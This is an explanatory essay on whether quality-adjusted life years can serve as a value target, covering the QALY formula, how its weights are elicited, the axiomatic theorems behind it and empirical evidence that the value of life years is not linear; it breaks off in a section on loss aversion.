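# Can quality-adjusted life years serve as a value target? The problem of linearity

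## What is a QALY, and what would it mean to aim at it?

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a unit of health that combines how long people live with how well they are during that time. One QALY is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts the same. Health economists developed the unit in the late 1960s and the 1970s to compare treatments with very different effects, such as a cancer drug that adds some months of life and a hip replacement that mainly relieves years of pain. Some writers have since proposed total life years, with or without the adjustment for quality, as a goal for governments or even machines. A QALY total is linear, so twice the years make twice the QALYs, other things equal. People's values may not be linear in the same way, and how much that matters depends on what the total is used for.

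### The formula

To count the QALYs in a stretch of life, divide it into periods during which the person's health stays the same. Each period has a length in years, *t*, and a quality weight, *w*, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Multiply each length by its weight and add up the results:

QALYs = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

If a patient has ten years left to live in a health state with a weight of 0.5, she has 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs ahead of her. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 without extending her life would give her 10 × 0.8 = 8 QALYs, a gain of 3. Three more years in full health would also add 3 QALYs, so the two benefits are equal under the formula.

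Real cases have more terms, but the calculation is the same. Suppose a man would live four years at 0.5 without an operation (2 QALYs), and one year at 0.3 followed by six years at 0.8 with it (5.1 QALYs). The operation gains 3.1 QALYs. *Annexe 3* (2020), part of a UK government review of how to value a year of life, explains that the gain is always the difference between two sums, one for the course of life with the treatment and one for what would have happened otherwise.

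In *Qalys* (1993), the philosopher and economist John Broome uses a slightly more general version, which also multiplies each year's weight by a discount factor so that later years can count for less than earlier ones. When all the discount factors are one, this gives the plain sum.

### Where the weights come from

Everything in the formula except the weights comes from measurements of time and survival data. To find a weight, researchers must first describe the health state and then have someone value it.

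Health economists usually describe a person's health with a standard questionnaire, most commonly the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version, a respondent marks one of three levels for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (3), which gives 243 possible profiles. Someone with the profile 11122 has moderate pain, moderate anxiety and no other problems. The digits are only labels, and a published table, called a value set, converts the profile into a weight. The UK table for the three-level version is based on interviews with 3,395 members of the public, who valued 42 of the 243 states; statisticians estimated the rest by regression. In that table, full health has a weight of 1, and 11122 loses 0.123 for the pain, 0.071 for the anxiety and 0.081 that is subtracted for any state short of full health,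 which leaves 0.725.

Behind such a table lie answers to rather strange questions. Imagine one respondent, and ask her about life with moderate pain in three ways.

In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks her to choose between ten years with the pain and a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until she has no preference. If that happens at eight years, the weight is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

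In a standard gamble, she chooses between ten years with the pain for certain and a treatment that will either give her ten years in full health or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the odds until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens when the chance of full health is 85%, the weight is 0.85.

On a rating scale, she marks a point on a line, drawn like a thermometer, from 0 for the worst health she can imagine to 100 for the best. Suppose she puts the pain at 70 and being dead at 10. Because being dead has to score 0 on the QALY scale, the researcher subtracts 10 from both the pain's score and the top score, then divides the first by the second, which gives (70 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or about 0.67.

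So the same woman may give the same pain a different weight under each of the three methods. The treatment in the first example gained 3 QALYs with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, but it would have gained only 2 if another method had put them at 0.6 and 0.8. Broome points out that the time trade-off gives the right weight only if the respondent does not discount her future years, and the standard gamble only if she is neutral about risk. He finds both conditions implausible. People also disagree about whether the general public should set the weights, since most of them have never been in the health states they are valuing.

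### Zero, one, and below zero

Zero on the QALY scale has a definite meaning, which Broome states in terms of choice. A quality of life scores zero if the person would be indifferent between any life and the same life with a year at that quality added to the end. Assigning 1 to good health only sets the size of the unit, like choosing the length of a metre, and that size matters only when comparing QALYs between people.

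Some health states have weights below zero. When a respondent in the UK survey preferred immediate death to ten years in a state, the interviewer instead offered a choice between immediate death and ten years that began in that state and ended in full health. The interviewer varied how many of the ten years were healthy until the respondent was indifferent. Someone who needs two healthy years to make up for eight bad ones gives the state a weight of −2 ÷ 8 = −0.25, since eight years at −0.25 and two years at 1 sum to zero.

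This follows directly from the formula, but it gave the analysts numbers they did not want. A respondent who needed nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months in a state implied a weight of −39. A few such answers would have outweighed everyone else's. The analysts therefore rescaled the negative answers so that none could fall below −1, and in the final table the worst state, with extreme problems on all five dimensions, has a weight of −0.594. They had statistical reasons, and perhaps psychological ones, since respondents may not have meant their answers as ratios. But a weight of −39 means that a year of agony cancels 39 healthy years, while −0.594 means that it cancels about seven months, so a decision about data handling settled how much extreme suffering counts. That hardly matters to an agency comparing two asthma inhalers, but it matters enormously to anyone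 who means the total to express how bad suffering is.

### The DALY

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is roughly the reverse of the QALY, because it measures health lost, so fewer is better. Disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. A woman who lives five years with a condition with a disability weight of 0.2, and then dies ten years short of a reference lifespan, accounts for 5 × 0.2 + 10 = 11 DALYs. A programme that prevents both the condition and the early death averts 11 DALYs. If the condition's QALY weight is 0.8, the programme also gains 11 QALYs.

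The DALY is not an exact mirror image of the QALY. Researchers obtain disability weights mainly by describing two people and asking members of the public which of them is healthier, whereas in a time trade-off respondents choose which life they would prefer to have. The DALY scale also counts no state as worse than dead. These differences hardly matter for linearity, because both units multiply time by a weight and add the results.

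Official users tend to describe the two units as measures of health, which sounds factual. Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, argues that the value choices in constructing them go well beyond those people generally recognise. Such a choice is easy to see, for example, in the treatment of states worse than dead.

### Origins and users

The idea of weighting years of life by their quality goes back to work by Herbert Klarman and colleagues in 1968 on the treatment of chronic kidney disease. Several groups proposed similar health indices over the next few years. Joseph Pliskin used the phrase "quality-adjusted life year" in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and it reached print in 1976 in an article by Richard Zeckhauser and Donald Shepard. In 1980, when the formula was already in use, Pliskin, Shepard and Milton Weinstein worked out the assumptions under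 which it correctly describes a person's preferences.

The best-known official user is England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. Its 2013 guidance for companies recommended QALYs as the measure of benefit, and *Annexe 3* describes comparing a treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold as commonplace there in 2020. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* (Zamora, Garrison and colleagues, 2021) reports that a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, recommended that US health plans use cost per QALY as a starting point when deciding whether to cover a new technology. The DALY is more common in poorer countries and in studies of how much illness a whole population bears.

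### Three things to do with a total

The QALY was originally meant to help health services with fixed budgets choose what to pay for. If a new treatment costs £12,000 more than the old one and gains 3 QALYs, it costs £4,000 per QALY, and the service can compare that figure with what its money would buy elsewhere. The people who make these comparisons seldom believe that the figure settles the decision. Zamora and colleagues concede that the usual calculation assumes a constant trade-off between length and quality of life, which may be wrong for an elderly person near death who cares more about the quality of the time left, but they still defend the QALY as a foundation for decisions. The task force likewise saw its methods as aids to a committee's deliberation, and a committee can notice when a number is misleading.

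A more ambitious use of QALYs is to measure how much good an action does. Broome understands them this way and asks how well they measure benefit. Even a perfect measure of benefit would leave out other considerations, such as fairness. Treating a young patient will usually do more good than treating an old one, because the young patient has longer to enjoy the result, but it may still be unfair to the old patient. Broome answers critics who call QALYs unfair by saying that they were never meant to measure fairness, which needs separate consideration. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good, use QALYs and DALYs even more loosely, as a general unit of value.

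It is a much larger step to say that only the total matters and that the right policy is whichever makes it largest. The total becomes a value target only with this step. Chandramohan, in *The Life-Years Movement*, takes it with life years, which he calls "the fundamental good". He holds that nothing may take priority over life years except more of them. A government that followed him would try to maximise its citizens' life years over the long term, which he takes to mean reaching and keeping the largest sustainable population. Its priorities would include lower infant mortality, fewer suicides and overdoses among the young, more families and less spending on the last months of life. He leaves open whose years should count, and thinks people will always disagree about it. He mentions "more and better human life-years" once, but the quantity he would maximise has no quality term, so a year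 in misery adds as much to it as a good one. A QALY total at least takes quality into account. In online discussions of artificial intelligence, people have also suggested life expectancy, or a DALY or QALY count, as a rough first goal for an AI system, on the grounds that it is easier to measure than happiness.

The same flaw in the formula causes very different harm in these three roles. A funding committee can overrule a bad figure, and someone who uses QALYs to measure benefit can still weigh fairness against it. But someone who adopts the QALY total as a value target has no basis for correcting it, because every consideration is either already counted in the total or assumed not to matter.

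### The objection and the first reply

The objection to such a target is that doubling the years may not double the value. The formula counts eighty years in full health as worth exactly twice as much as forty, with the eightieth year adding as much as the first. Many people doubt this, and the formula alone doesn't justify it.

People's choices between outcomes that are certain show how they rank lives, but not how much better one life is for them than another. Broome imagines a patient, Amanda, who does not discount the future and is indifferent between ten years in a particular state of poor health and five years in good health. The poor state therefore has a weight of 0.5, and each life contains five QALYs. Ten years in good health would give her ten QALYs, but her choices don't establish that this would be twice as good for her as five healthy years. If the goodness of a life rose with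 the square root of its QALYs, she would make the same choices, but ten healthy years would be only about 1.4 times as good for her as five.

While Amanda is the only person affected, the choice of scale makes no practical difference, because both scales rank her possible lives in the same order. But suppose a hospital must choose between giving one dying patient ten healthy years and giving two dying patients five each. The QALY totals are equal, but on the square-root scale the two shorter lives together are worth about 40% more than the single longer one. Amounts of good therefore matter as soon as there are several people to help. Broome holds that we cannot work out these amounts from preferences alone, and that the missing assumptions have to come from ethics. He still cautiously favours QALYs as a first approach to measuring benefit, but a value target requires a good deal more than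 that.

Defenders of the total can reply that the quality weight can account for the difference. If the second forty years of a long life are worth less than the first, there is presumably a reason, such as boredom or the death of friends. Those years are then of lower quality and should have a lower weight. If they get a weight of 0.5, the eighty-year life comes to 60 QALYs instead of 80. Value is then no longer proportional to calendar years, even though the formula is unchanged.

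The reply shows that doubts about plain life years do not automatically carry over to quality-adjusted ones, but it requires a different weight from the one health economists have measured. The EQ-5D does not measure boredom or the loss of friends, so a healthy but lonely woman of ninety with the profile 11111 gets a weight of 1. Someone could widen the weight to cover whatever makes a year good or bad, but they would have to know what that is before calculating any QALYs.

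That leaves two claims to test. The objector claims that the value of life does not rise in proportion to its length, even when quality stays the same. The defender claims that wherever value seems not to be proportional to length, a better quality weight would restore the proportion, and that people could still measure such a weight.

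## Which linear assumptions does a QALY total make?

A QALY total is linear in at least five ways: in the length of a life, in the quality weight, across the years of one life, across people, and in probability. Someone can accept some of these assumptions and reject others, and evidence against one may not count against the rest. Each assumption commits anyone who uses the total to ranking certain pairs of options equally, and the assumptions are easiest to understand through these pairs.

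### Five pairs of options

Linearity in duration means that twenty years at a given quality count for twice as much as ten. If a healthy woman would die at 20 without a treatment that keeps her alive and well until 30, the treatment gains 10 QALYs. If she would instead die at 70 without a treatment that keeps her alive and well until 80, that treatment also gains 10 QALYs. The two treatments therefore rank equally, even though in the second case she would already have had a long life.

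A QALY total counts steps of the same size on the weight scale equally, wherever they occur. Raising a patient's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 1. Survey respondents normally value each health state by itself rather than comparing improvements like these, and analysts then subtract one value from another. *Comparing increments in utility of health. An individual-based approach* argues that this subtraction could lead health services to allocate resources badly, and that valuing the changes directly would reflect individual preferences better.

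The total is linear in length and in the weight when the other is held fixed, but doubling both makes it four times as large. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, use a pair of gambles to illustrate a good reason for multiplying length and weight instead of adding them. One gamble offers an even chance of a year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The other offers an even chance of a year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. Most of us would choose the first. If length and quality made separate contributions that we could add, the gambles would be equally attractive, because each offers the same chances of a long life and of good health. Multiplying them, with a weight of 0.4 for poor health, gives the first gamble an average of 12.7 QALYs and the second 5.5.

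Adding up the years of one life makes their order irrelevant. Bleichrodt's doctoral thesis, *Applications of utility theory in the economic evaluation of health care* (1996), uses the example of a skin disease with a weight of 0.5 when severe and 0.8 when light. Ten years with the light form come to 8 QALYs. Four years with the severe form followed by six years with clear skin also come to 8, as do six clear years followed by four severe ones. A patient who cares whether her health is improving or declining will not find these lives equally good.

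When QALYs are summed across people, the total depends only on how many there are, not on who has them. Suppose a programme has given one patient three QALYs and another patient one, and it can give one more. The final allocation can be four and one or three and two, and the total is five either way.

When outcomes are uncertain, the total becomes an expected total, which is linear in probability. Twenty healthy years for certain then rank equally with an even chance of forty healthy years or immediate death. A person can refuse this gamble for different reasons. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models*, separates the shape of a person's utility function from the way she weighs probabilities, and notes that the shape may have two sources. The second twenty years may add less for her than the first, or she may dislike risk as such. She may also give a 50% chance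 less than half the weight of a certainty. So her refusal does not by itself show that she values later years less.

Amanda, the patient in Broome's example, accepts the linear way the QALY formula adds up her years, but she does not maximise their expected total. She always prefers the life with more QALYs when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain, Broome has her maximise the expected square root of her QALYs. Ten years in her state of poor health, which has a weight of 0.5, are then as good to her as a 71% chance of ten healthy years and a 29% chance of immediate death.

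### The three conditions of 1980

Health economists have proved theorems about when QALYs correctly describe a patient's preferences. These theorems list conditions on her choices and prove that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected QALYs.

In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980), Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein had in mind coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease, where the choice of treatment may depend on how a patient trades length of life against health. They considered lives in which health stays the same until death, and they assumed expected utility theory, in which a person prefers the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. They needed three further conditions to derive the QALY formula.

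One condition is utility independence, which has two parts, both required by the theorem. Length of life is utility independent of quality if a person's preferences between gambles over length do not depend on the health state in which she would spend the years. If she prefers ten healthy years for certain to an even chance of five or twenty healthy years, she must make the same choice when all the years would be painful but still worth living. Quality is utility independent of length if her preferences between gambles over health, for a fixed number of years, do not depend on that number.

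A QALY total also requires constant proportional trade-off. A person who would give up two of her last ten years to be free of pain would also give up ten of her last fifty. The last condition is risk neutrality over life years, which means she is indifferent between a gamble over years of life and the certainty of living the gamble's average number of years.

Miyamoto and colleagues explain what each condition contributes. Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off, with some technical assumptions, already imply that the utility of living *T* years in health state *Q* has the form

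U(Q,T) = V(Q) × Tʳ

where V(Q) is a number for the health state and *r* is some positive power. The two conditions make utility a product of one part that depends on health and another that depends on length. Constant proportional trade-off also means that reducing the length by a given share must always reduce the second part by a fixed share, and only powers of *T* behave in this way. Risk neutrality then sets *r* at 1, which gives the QALY formula. For Amanda, *r* is one half.

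The value of *r*, and so risk neutrality, matters only in choices between gambles. When outcomes are certain, anyone who satisfies the first two conditions will choose the life with more QALYs, provided that health is constant and the weights come from time trade-offs.

Broome finds this analysis unsatisfactory. It covers only lives of constant quality, and he thinks it brings in gambles before they are needed. He objects mainly that constant proportional trade-off is too specific for a general theory and implausible in any case. This assumption rules out discounting. Someone who cares less about distant years will give up a larger share of a long life than of a short one, because the years she gives up come at the end.

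### A shorter proof

In *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997) showed that two of the three conditions are unnecessary. They still assumed expected utility theory and lives of constant health, but beyond that their proof needs only risk neutrality in every health state and a condition so weak that it is hard to deny.

Start with a single health state, *Q*. Risk neutrality means that a person is indifferent between two options. The first is a gamble that gives her *T* years in that state with probability *p* and *S* years otherwise. The second is the average of the two lengths, pT + (1 − p)S years, for certain. By expected utility theory, the gamble's utility is the corresponding average of U(Q,T) and U(Q,S). The average length must therefore always have the average utility, and a graph of utility against years is a straight line. Every straight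 line has a starting height and a slope, so

U(Q,T) = C(Q) + V(Q)T

where C(Q) is the starting height for that state and V(Q) is the slope.

Risk neutrality in each health state does not by itself give the QALY formula, because the utility lines for different states may start at different heights. Suppose a man's utility for *T* years is *T* in full health and 2 + 0.5*T* in moderate pain. He is risk neutral in both states, but he prefers two years in pain (utility 3) to two healthy years (utility 2), and ten healthy years (10) to ten in pain (7). No single quality weight for the pain is consistent with both preferences.

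The zero condition is that all health states are equally valuable when they last no time. It rules out this man, who gives zero years in pain a utility of 2 and zero years in full health a utility of 0, although both amount to dying at once. Miyamoto and colleagues point out that the two outcomes differ only in notation, so no experiment could find a violation. Less formally, Miyamoto compares ten years in excellent health with ten in mediocre health, then does the same for five years, five days and five seconds. The difference in value shrinks towards zero as the time does. Under the zero condition, C(Q) is therefore the same number, *C*, for every health state, and all the lines start from one point.

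The last step is to drop the constant. Subtracting *C* from the utility of every outcome lowers every gamble's average by the same amount, so it changes no preference between them. What remains is

U(Q,T) = V(Q)T

If we set the value of full health to 1, V(Q) is the quality weight and the utility of a life is its number of QALYs. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected QALYs over lives of constant health is risk neutral in every state and satisfies the zero condition.

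The other conditions from 1980 now follow. Constant proportional trade-off holds because, if a year in pain has half the value of a year in full health, then *T* years in pain are as good to the person as *T*/2 healthy years, for any *T*. Both halves of utility independence hold because gambles over length depend only on the average number of years, and gambles over health depend only on the average weight.

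Miyamoto and colleagues extended the theorem to states worse than dead, whose lines slope downwards from the same starting point. The 1980 theorem could not cover these states, because no number of healthy years is as bad as ten years of agony. With the extended theorem, analysts can also add a new health state to a working QALY model by checking only that people are risk neutral about years spent in that state.

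### Where a critic should aim

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that critics of QALYs should attack risk neutrality. Someone who accepts risk neutrality and the zero condition cannot consistently reject constant proportional trade-off or utility independence. So evidence against constant proportional trade-off is also evidence against risk neutrality in at least one health state.

Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient who found his state of health almost intolerable but wanted to live at least five more years, to see his son graduate from high school. Suppose that each further year in that state is worth having until the graduation and worse than nothing after it. Then five years are better for him than either none or ten, and he would not swap them for an even chance of none or ten, so he is not risk neutral. He also violates constant proportional trade-off, because years in his present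 state lose their value to him after the graduation, while healthy years do not.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that people are generally not risk neutral about life years. They regard QALYs as an approximation at best, and do not intend their theorem as a defence of them.

Their advice to critics is sound on whether QALYs can serve as a utility function, but less helpful for the objection that twenty years may not be twice as good as ten. Amanda is not risk neutral, but she may still get twice as much good from twenty healthy years as from ten and dislike gambling with them. The theorem also depends on expected utility theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate that theory, but keep it as the prevailing guide to how decisions ought to be made. Outside it, a person's utility could be linear in her years and she could still refuse a fair gamble, because she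 gives middling probabilities too little weight. Showing that people are not risk neutral would therefore not settle whether the value of a life is proportional to its length.

### When health changes over time

The theorems so far apply only to lives spent in one state of health. Most lives pass through several, and adding up the years of such a life requires additive separability, meaning that each year's contribution does not depend on what the other years are like. Analysts usually assume this, in part because it lets them use Markov models, which simulate patients moving between health states year by year. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that adding up periods may be the most questionable simplification behind QALYs.

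Broome derives the sum without using gambles over lives, although he borrows the mathematics from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty. Savage considered a person who does not know which of several possible states of the world is the actual one. Each act open to her has a consequence in each state. Leaving her umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and having less to carry if it stays dry. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between acts satisfy his seven postulates ranks the acts by a sum, in which the utility of each consequence is multiplied by the probability of the state where it occurs.

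Broome replaces states of the world with the moments of a life. The quality of life at a moment takes the place of a consequence, and a whole course of life takes the place of an act. Since the proof does not depend on what the symbols stand for, the same postulates now imply that a person ranks lives by a sum over time:

∫ r(t) v(q(t)) dt

Here q(t) is the quality of her life at time *t*, *v* gives the value of that quality, and r(t) is the importance of that moment in her preferences. The term r(t) is the discount factor in Broome's theory and would be a probability in Savage's.

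Additive separability enters through Savage's second postulate, the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences when it rains, a person's preference between them should depend only on their consequences when it stays dry. Applied to time, this means that if two lives are identical up to the age of sixty, a person's preference between them should depend only on what happens afterwards, whatever the first sixty years were like. Suppose a woman who was healthy until sixty would rather spend her sixties active and in some pain than inactive and comfortable. The postulate requires her to have the same preference if she was ill until sixty, even if after so much pain she would long for comfort. Broome considers this the most dubious of his conditions, but every additive ranking of lives must satisfy it.

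Lives of different lengths require a further assumption. In Savage's theory every act has a consequence in every state, but a woman who dies at fifty has no quality of life at sixty. Broome therefore derives the sum for lives of the greatest possible length, then extends shorter lives to that length with imaginary years at the quality that scores zero, which add nothing to the total. Like the zero condition, this step fixes where zero lies, but it assumes far more. It requires that some quality of life scores zero however long the woman has lived and whatever her life has been like. A woman who would welcome a year confined to bed at forty but be indifferent to one at ninety-five violates this assumption.

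Bleichrodt derives the sum from preferences over gambles on changing health. His central condition is additive independence, under which a person cares only about the chance of each level of health in each period, and not about how good and bad periods are combined. Suppose a patient has two decades left, and each will be either good, with a weight of 1, or bad, with a weight of 0.2. One treatment offers an even chance of two good decades or two bad ones. Another offers an even chance of a good decade followed by a bad one, or a bad decade followed by a good one. Each decade has a 50% chance of being good under both treatments, so additive independence requires the patient to be indifferent between them.

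In QALYs, the first treatment is an even chance of 20 or 4, while the second gives 12 for certain. Someone who is indifferent between them is risk neutral about QALYs. Broome uses a theorem of W. M. Gorman's to make the same point generally. If a person's preferences between gambles over quality are separable between times, that person must be risk neutral about QALYs. Broome finds such risk neutrality implausible. His own condition applies only to lives without uncertainty, so Amanda can satisfy it. Bleichrodt also doubts additive independence and expects most people to prefer the second treatment, which guarantees one good decade. Even with additive independence, to reach the QALY sum he must also assume that the person's preferences between health states stay the same throughout life and that an improvement counts equally whenever it comes.

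### From one person's choices to goodness and to other people

All these theorems derive a formula that describes one person's preferences. As with Amanda, such a formula need not measure how good a life is, even when the person is risk neutral about QALYs. Broome's second patient, Basil, is risk neutral in this way, and is indifferent between ten years in a particular state of poor health and an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death. If he likes taking risks, the healthy years might still be only one and a half times as good for him as the years in poor health.

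Comparisons between improvements raise a similar problem. A health service wants to know how much each treatment would gain, but Bleichrodt acknowledges in a footnote that differences between utilities are meaningful only under further axioms. Basil is indifferent between an even chance of a decade at 0.4 or 0.8 and an even chance of a decade at 0.2 or 1. His indifference between these gambles does not show that the step from 0.2 to 0.4 would do him as much good as the step from 0.8 to 1.

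Broome adds two assumptions to get from preferences to goodness, and describes both as ethical. The first is that the goodness of a life is the total of the good it contains at each time. The second is that the good at any time depends only on the quality of life at that time. Under these assumptions, undiscounted QALYs measure a person's good, provided that the weights reflect how good each quality of life is for her.

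Adding one person's QALYs to another's requires a separate theorem. Bleichrodt gives one that builds on work by the economist John Harsanyi and concerns how a society should rank allocations of QALYs, including uncertain ones. The theorem assumes that each individual's preferences and society's preferences obey expected utility theory. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, and that it does not matter which person receives which amount. Together these conditions are equivalent to ranking programmes by the expected total of everyone's QALYs.

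Under the last condition, anonymity, three QALYs for Ann and two for Bob count the same as two for Ann and three for Bob. The remaining conditions are also needed to make either distribution equal to four QALYs for one person and one for the other.

Bleichrodt compares three programmes for two patients to show how much those conditions require. The first gives Ann one QALY for certain and Bob nothing. In the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets the QALY. In the third, both get a QALY if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. Each programme has an expected total of one QALY, so all three must rank equally. Someone who prefers the second to the first, because it gives Bob a chance, must deny that society's preferences should obey expected utility theory. Someone who prefers the third to the second, because it leaves the patients equal, must reject the rule about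 unanimous indifference, since each patient has a 50% chance of a QALY either way. Both people could be risk neutral about their own life years.

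## Do people's choices about their own lives fit the assumptions?

If QALYs described what people want for their own lives, the weight someone gives to a health state would not depend on whether an interviewer asks about ten years in it or thirty. Researchers can check this by asking the same person both questions. Very few people give answers that match exactly, and whether the other people's answers fit the assumption depends on how much of the mismatch we attribute to imprecision.

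### Ten years or thirty

In *The Validity of QALYs*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) tested 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam, using health states typical of back pain and rheumatism. In the worse of the two main states, a person cannot do some tasks at home or at work and often has moderate to severe pain. Each student valued one of these states by time trade-off, once for ten years and once for thirty, and then did the same by standard gamble. The two time trade-off weights should be equal if constant proportional trade-off holds, and the two standard gamble weights should be equal if utility independence holds.

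The students had little experience of such illnesses or of trading away years of life, so the researchers invited them to mark a range of answers they found it hard to choose between. Many gave a single figure anyway. The researchers assigned these students a range based on the median imprecision of the students who had marked ranges. They counted a student as consistent if the student's two ranges overlapped.

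| Condition | Exact match | Allowing for the students' own ranges | Allowing also for the assigned ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional trade-off | 22.7% | 37.0% | 90.1% |
| Utility independence | 13.4% | 18.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10.5% | 68.6% |

The assigned ranges account for most of the improvement. For time trade-offs they extended 0.075 on either side of the answer, so the ranges for two weights could overlap even if the weights differed by 0.15. This is a very generous test. A student who found six healthy years as good as ten years in pain would pass if her answer for thirty years in pain was anywhere from 13.5 to 22.5 healthy years. Bleichrodt and Johannesson treat the figures in the last column as maximums and those in the middle column as minimums. They find it hard to believe that anyone was certain about such unfamiliar choices, but they admit that students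 who chose not to give a range may have had fairly precise preferences.

The direction of the mismatches is more informative. In the time trade-offs, 68 students gave the higher weight to ten years and 65 to thirty, as we would expect if people were consistent but imprecise. In the standard gambles, 108 gave the higher weight to ten years and only 41 to thirty, an imbalance that imprecision alone cannot explain. The students' choices therefore fit constant proportional trade-off on average but systematically violate utility independence.

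Later studies have also found violations of constant proportional trade-off, but not always in the same direction. *The time horizon matters* compared a ten-year horizon with a longer one based on life expectancy. Among 101 respondents, the mean time trade-off weight for a severe health state was 0.39 with the ten-year horizon and 0.33 with the longer one, so on average they would give up a larger share of a longer life. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) found higher weights for longer durations and noted that most earlier studies had found the opposite.

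Attema and Brouwer's result is harder for a defender of QALYs to explain. Discounting alone could make people give up different shares of a short life and a long one, so the researchers corrected the answers for differences in how much people value earlier and later years. After this correction, the share of value people gave up still varied with the length of the life. It seems that how bad a health state is for people can depend on how long it lasts, in which case no adjustment to the time part of the formula will be enough.

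### How the value of time curves

Gambles are the obvious way to test whether people value later years less, but the results are hard to interpret. In one study of testicular cancer patients, the median patient was indifferent between four healthy years for certain and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. The gamble's expected value is five QALYs. The patient may accept four because he values later years less, or he may value every year equally but treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%.

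Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, avoided this problem. They interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona, who imagined having one of two equally likely diseases, A or B. One treatment would give them 55 healthy years if they had A and none if they had B. The other would give them 45 years if they had A and some smaller number if they had B, which each student adjusted until the treatments were equally attractive. The median answer was 2.3 years, so gaining 2.3 years under disease B made up for losing ten under disease A.

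The interviewer then raised the first treatment's outcome under disease B to the student's own answer and asked again. The median answer was 5.1 years. The step from 2.3 to 5.1 years made up for the same loss as the first step had, so the two steps must be equally valuable. This holds however the students weigh a 50% chance, because the chance is the same in both questions. Four more rounds gave medians of 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. On these figures, the first 2.3 years were worth as much as the last 5.3.

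The curve was concave for 59% of the students, straight for 27% and convex for 2%. In a second experiment, with 32 students, it was concave for 75% when the years involved back pain and 78% when they involved migraine. The curves for the different health states did not differ significantly once Bleichrodt and Pinto allowed for the number of comparisons. They concluded that multiplying a weight for health by a value for time is reasonable, but that the value for time is not proportional to the number of years.

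A defender might reply that the students valued later years less because they expected to be frail by then, which would lower the quality of those years. Bleichrodt and Pinto argue that if this were right, the curve should have bent more for years in good health, where there is more health to lose, and it did not. The reply also fits poorly with the range of years, since a student in her early twenties would only be in her mid-forties after 22.6 years, and few people expect to be frail at that age.

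Craig, Rand and colleagues, in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* (2018), used a far larger sample and no gambles. Their 5,367 respondents each made 30 to 40 choices online between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. The formula that best described the choices was

value = weight × (length of life)^0.415

Under this formula, doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.33 times as valuable. The formula also changes the weights. If ten years in poor health are as good as five healthy years, the weight for poor health is 0.75, whereas the ordinary formula makes it 0.5. The "constant proportionality" in the title means that value is proportional to length. The formula drops that assumption but still satisfies constant proportional trade-off, as does any formula that uses a power of time.

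Despite the large sample, the exponent is very uncertain because it changed with the unit of time used in the survey. It was 0.403 for lifespans in days, 0.509 in weeks, 0.541 in months and 0.654 in years. With an exponent of 0.654, doubling the length of a life makes it 1.57 times as valuable. Perhaps no single power fits both short and long periods, or perhaps respondents reacted to the size of the number on the screen. In either case, 0.415 is a poor estimate of how quickly extra life loses value. Craig and colleagues also warn that government agencies may favour a longer time horizon than the public does.

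### Discounting

The simplest explanation for a concave curve is that people discount later years. Discounting lowers time trade-off weights because respondents give up years from the end of their lives.

*Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y with time trade-off* (Lipman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to correct for this. In its example, a respondent finds six healthy years as good as ten in poor health, which ordinarily gives a weight of 0.6. Her answers to other questions show that the next eight years matter as much to her as the twelve after that. If the next twenty years are worth 1 to her, the first six are worth 0.40 and the first ten are worth 0.625. The corrected weight is 0.40 ÷ 0.625 = 0.64.

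People differ greatly in how they discount. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, interviewed 150 Dutch adults. They asked whether each person would rather have good health first and back pain later or the reverse, and varied the time of the switch until the person had no preference. The median respondent valued the first ten years and the second ten equally, as the QALY formula requires. But only 13% weighted the years equally overall. Another 37% gave more weight to earlier years, and 49% gave more weight to later ones. The average was close to linear because these opposite departures cancelled out.

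People may discount later years because they fail to imagine them. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, tested whether imagining those years reduces the discounting. Of 150 adults in the UK, some described in detail their lives in ten and twenty years with moderate health problems, while the others recalled recent events such as meals. Most people in both groups discounted later years, and the exercise made no significant difference. One short exercise can't rule out a failure of imagination, but similar exercises have reduced discounting in decisions about food, smoking and money.

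### Loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency to count losses more heavily than equal gains, distorts the weights in the other direction. In a time trade-off, the respondent starts with ten years in poor health and says how many of them she would give up for full health. She may see the shorter life as a loss and give up too few years.

Take the respondent who thinks eight healthy years as good as ten years in pain, which gives a weight of 0.8. Call the true weight *w*. Full health improves each of her eight years by 1 − *w*, and she loses two years that are worth *w* each. If lost years count double for her, the gain and the loss are equal when

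8(1 − w) = 2 × 2w

which makes *w* about 0.67.

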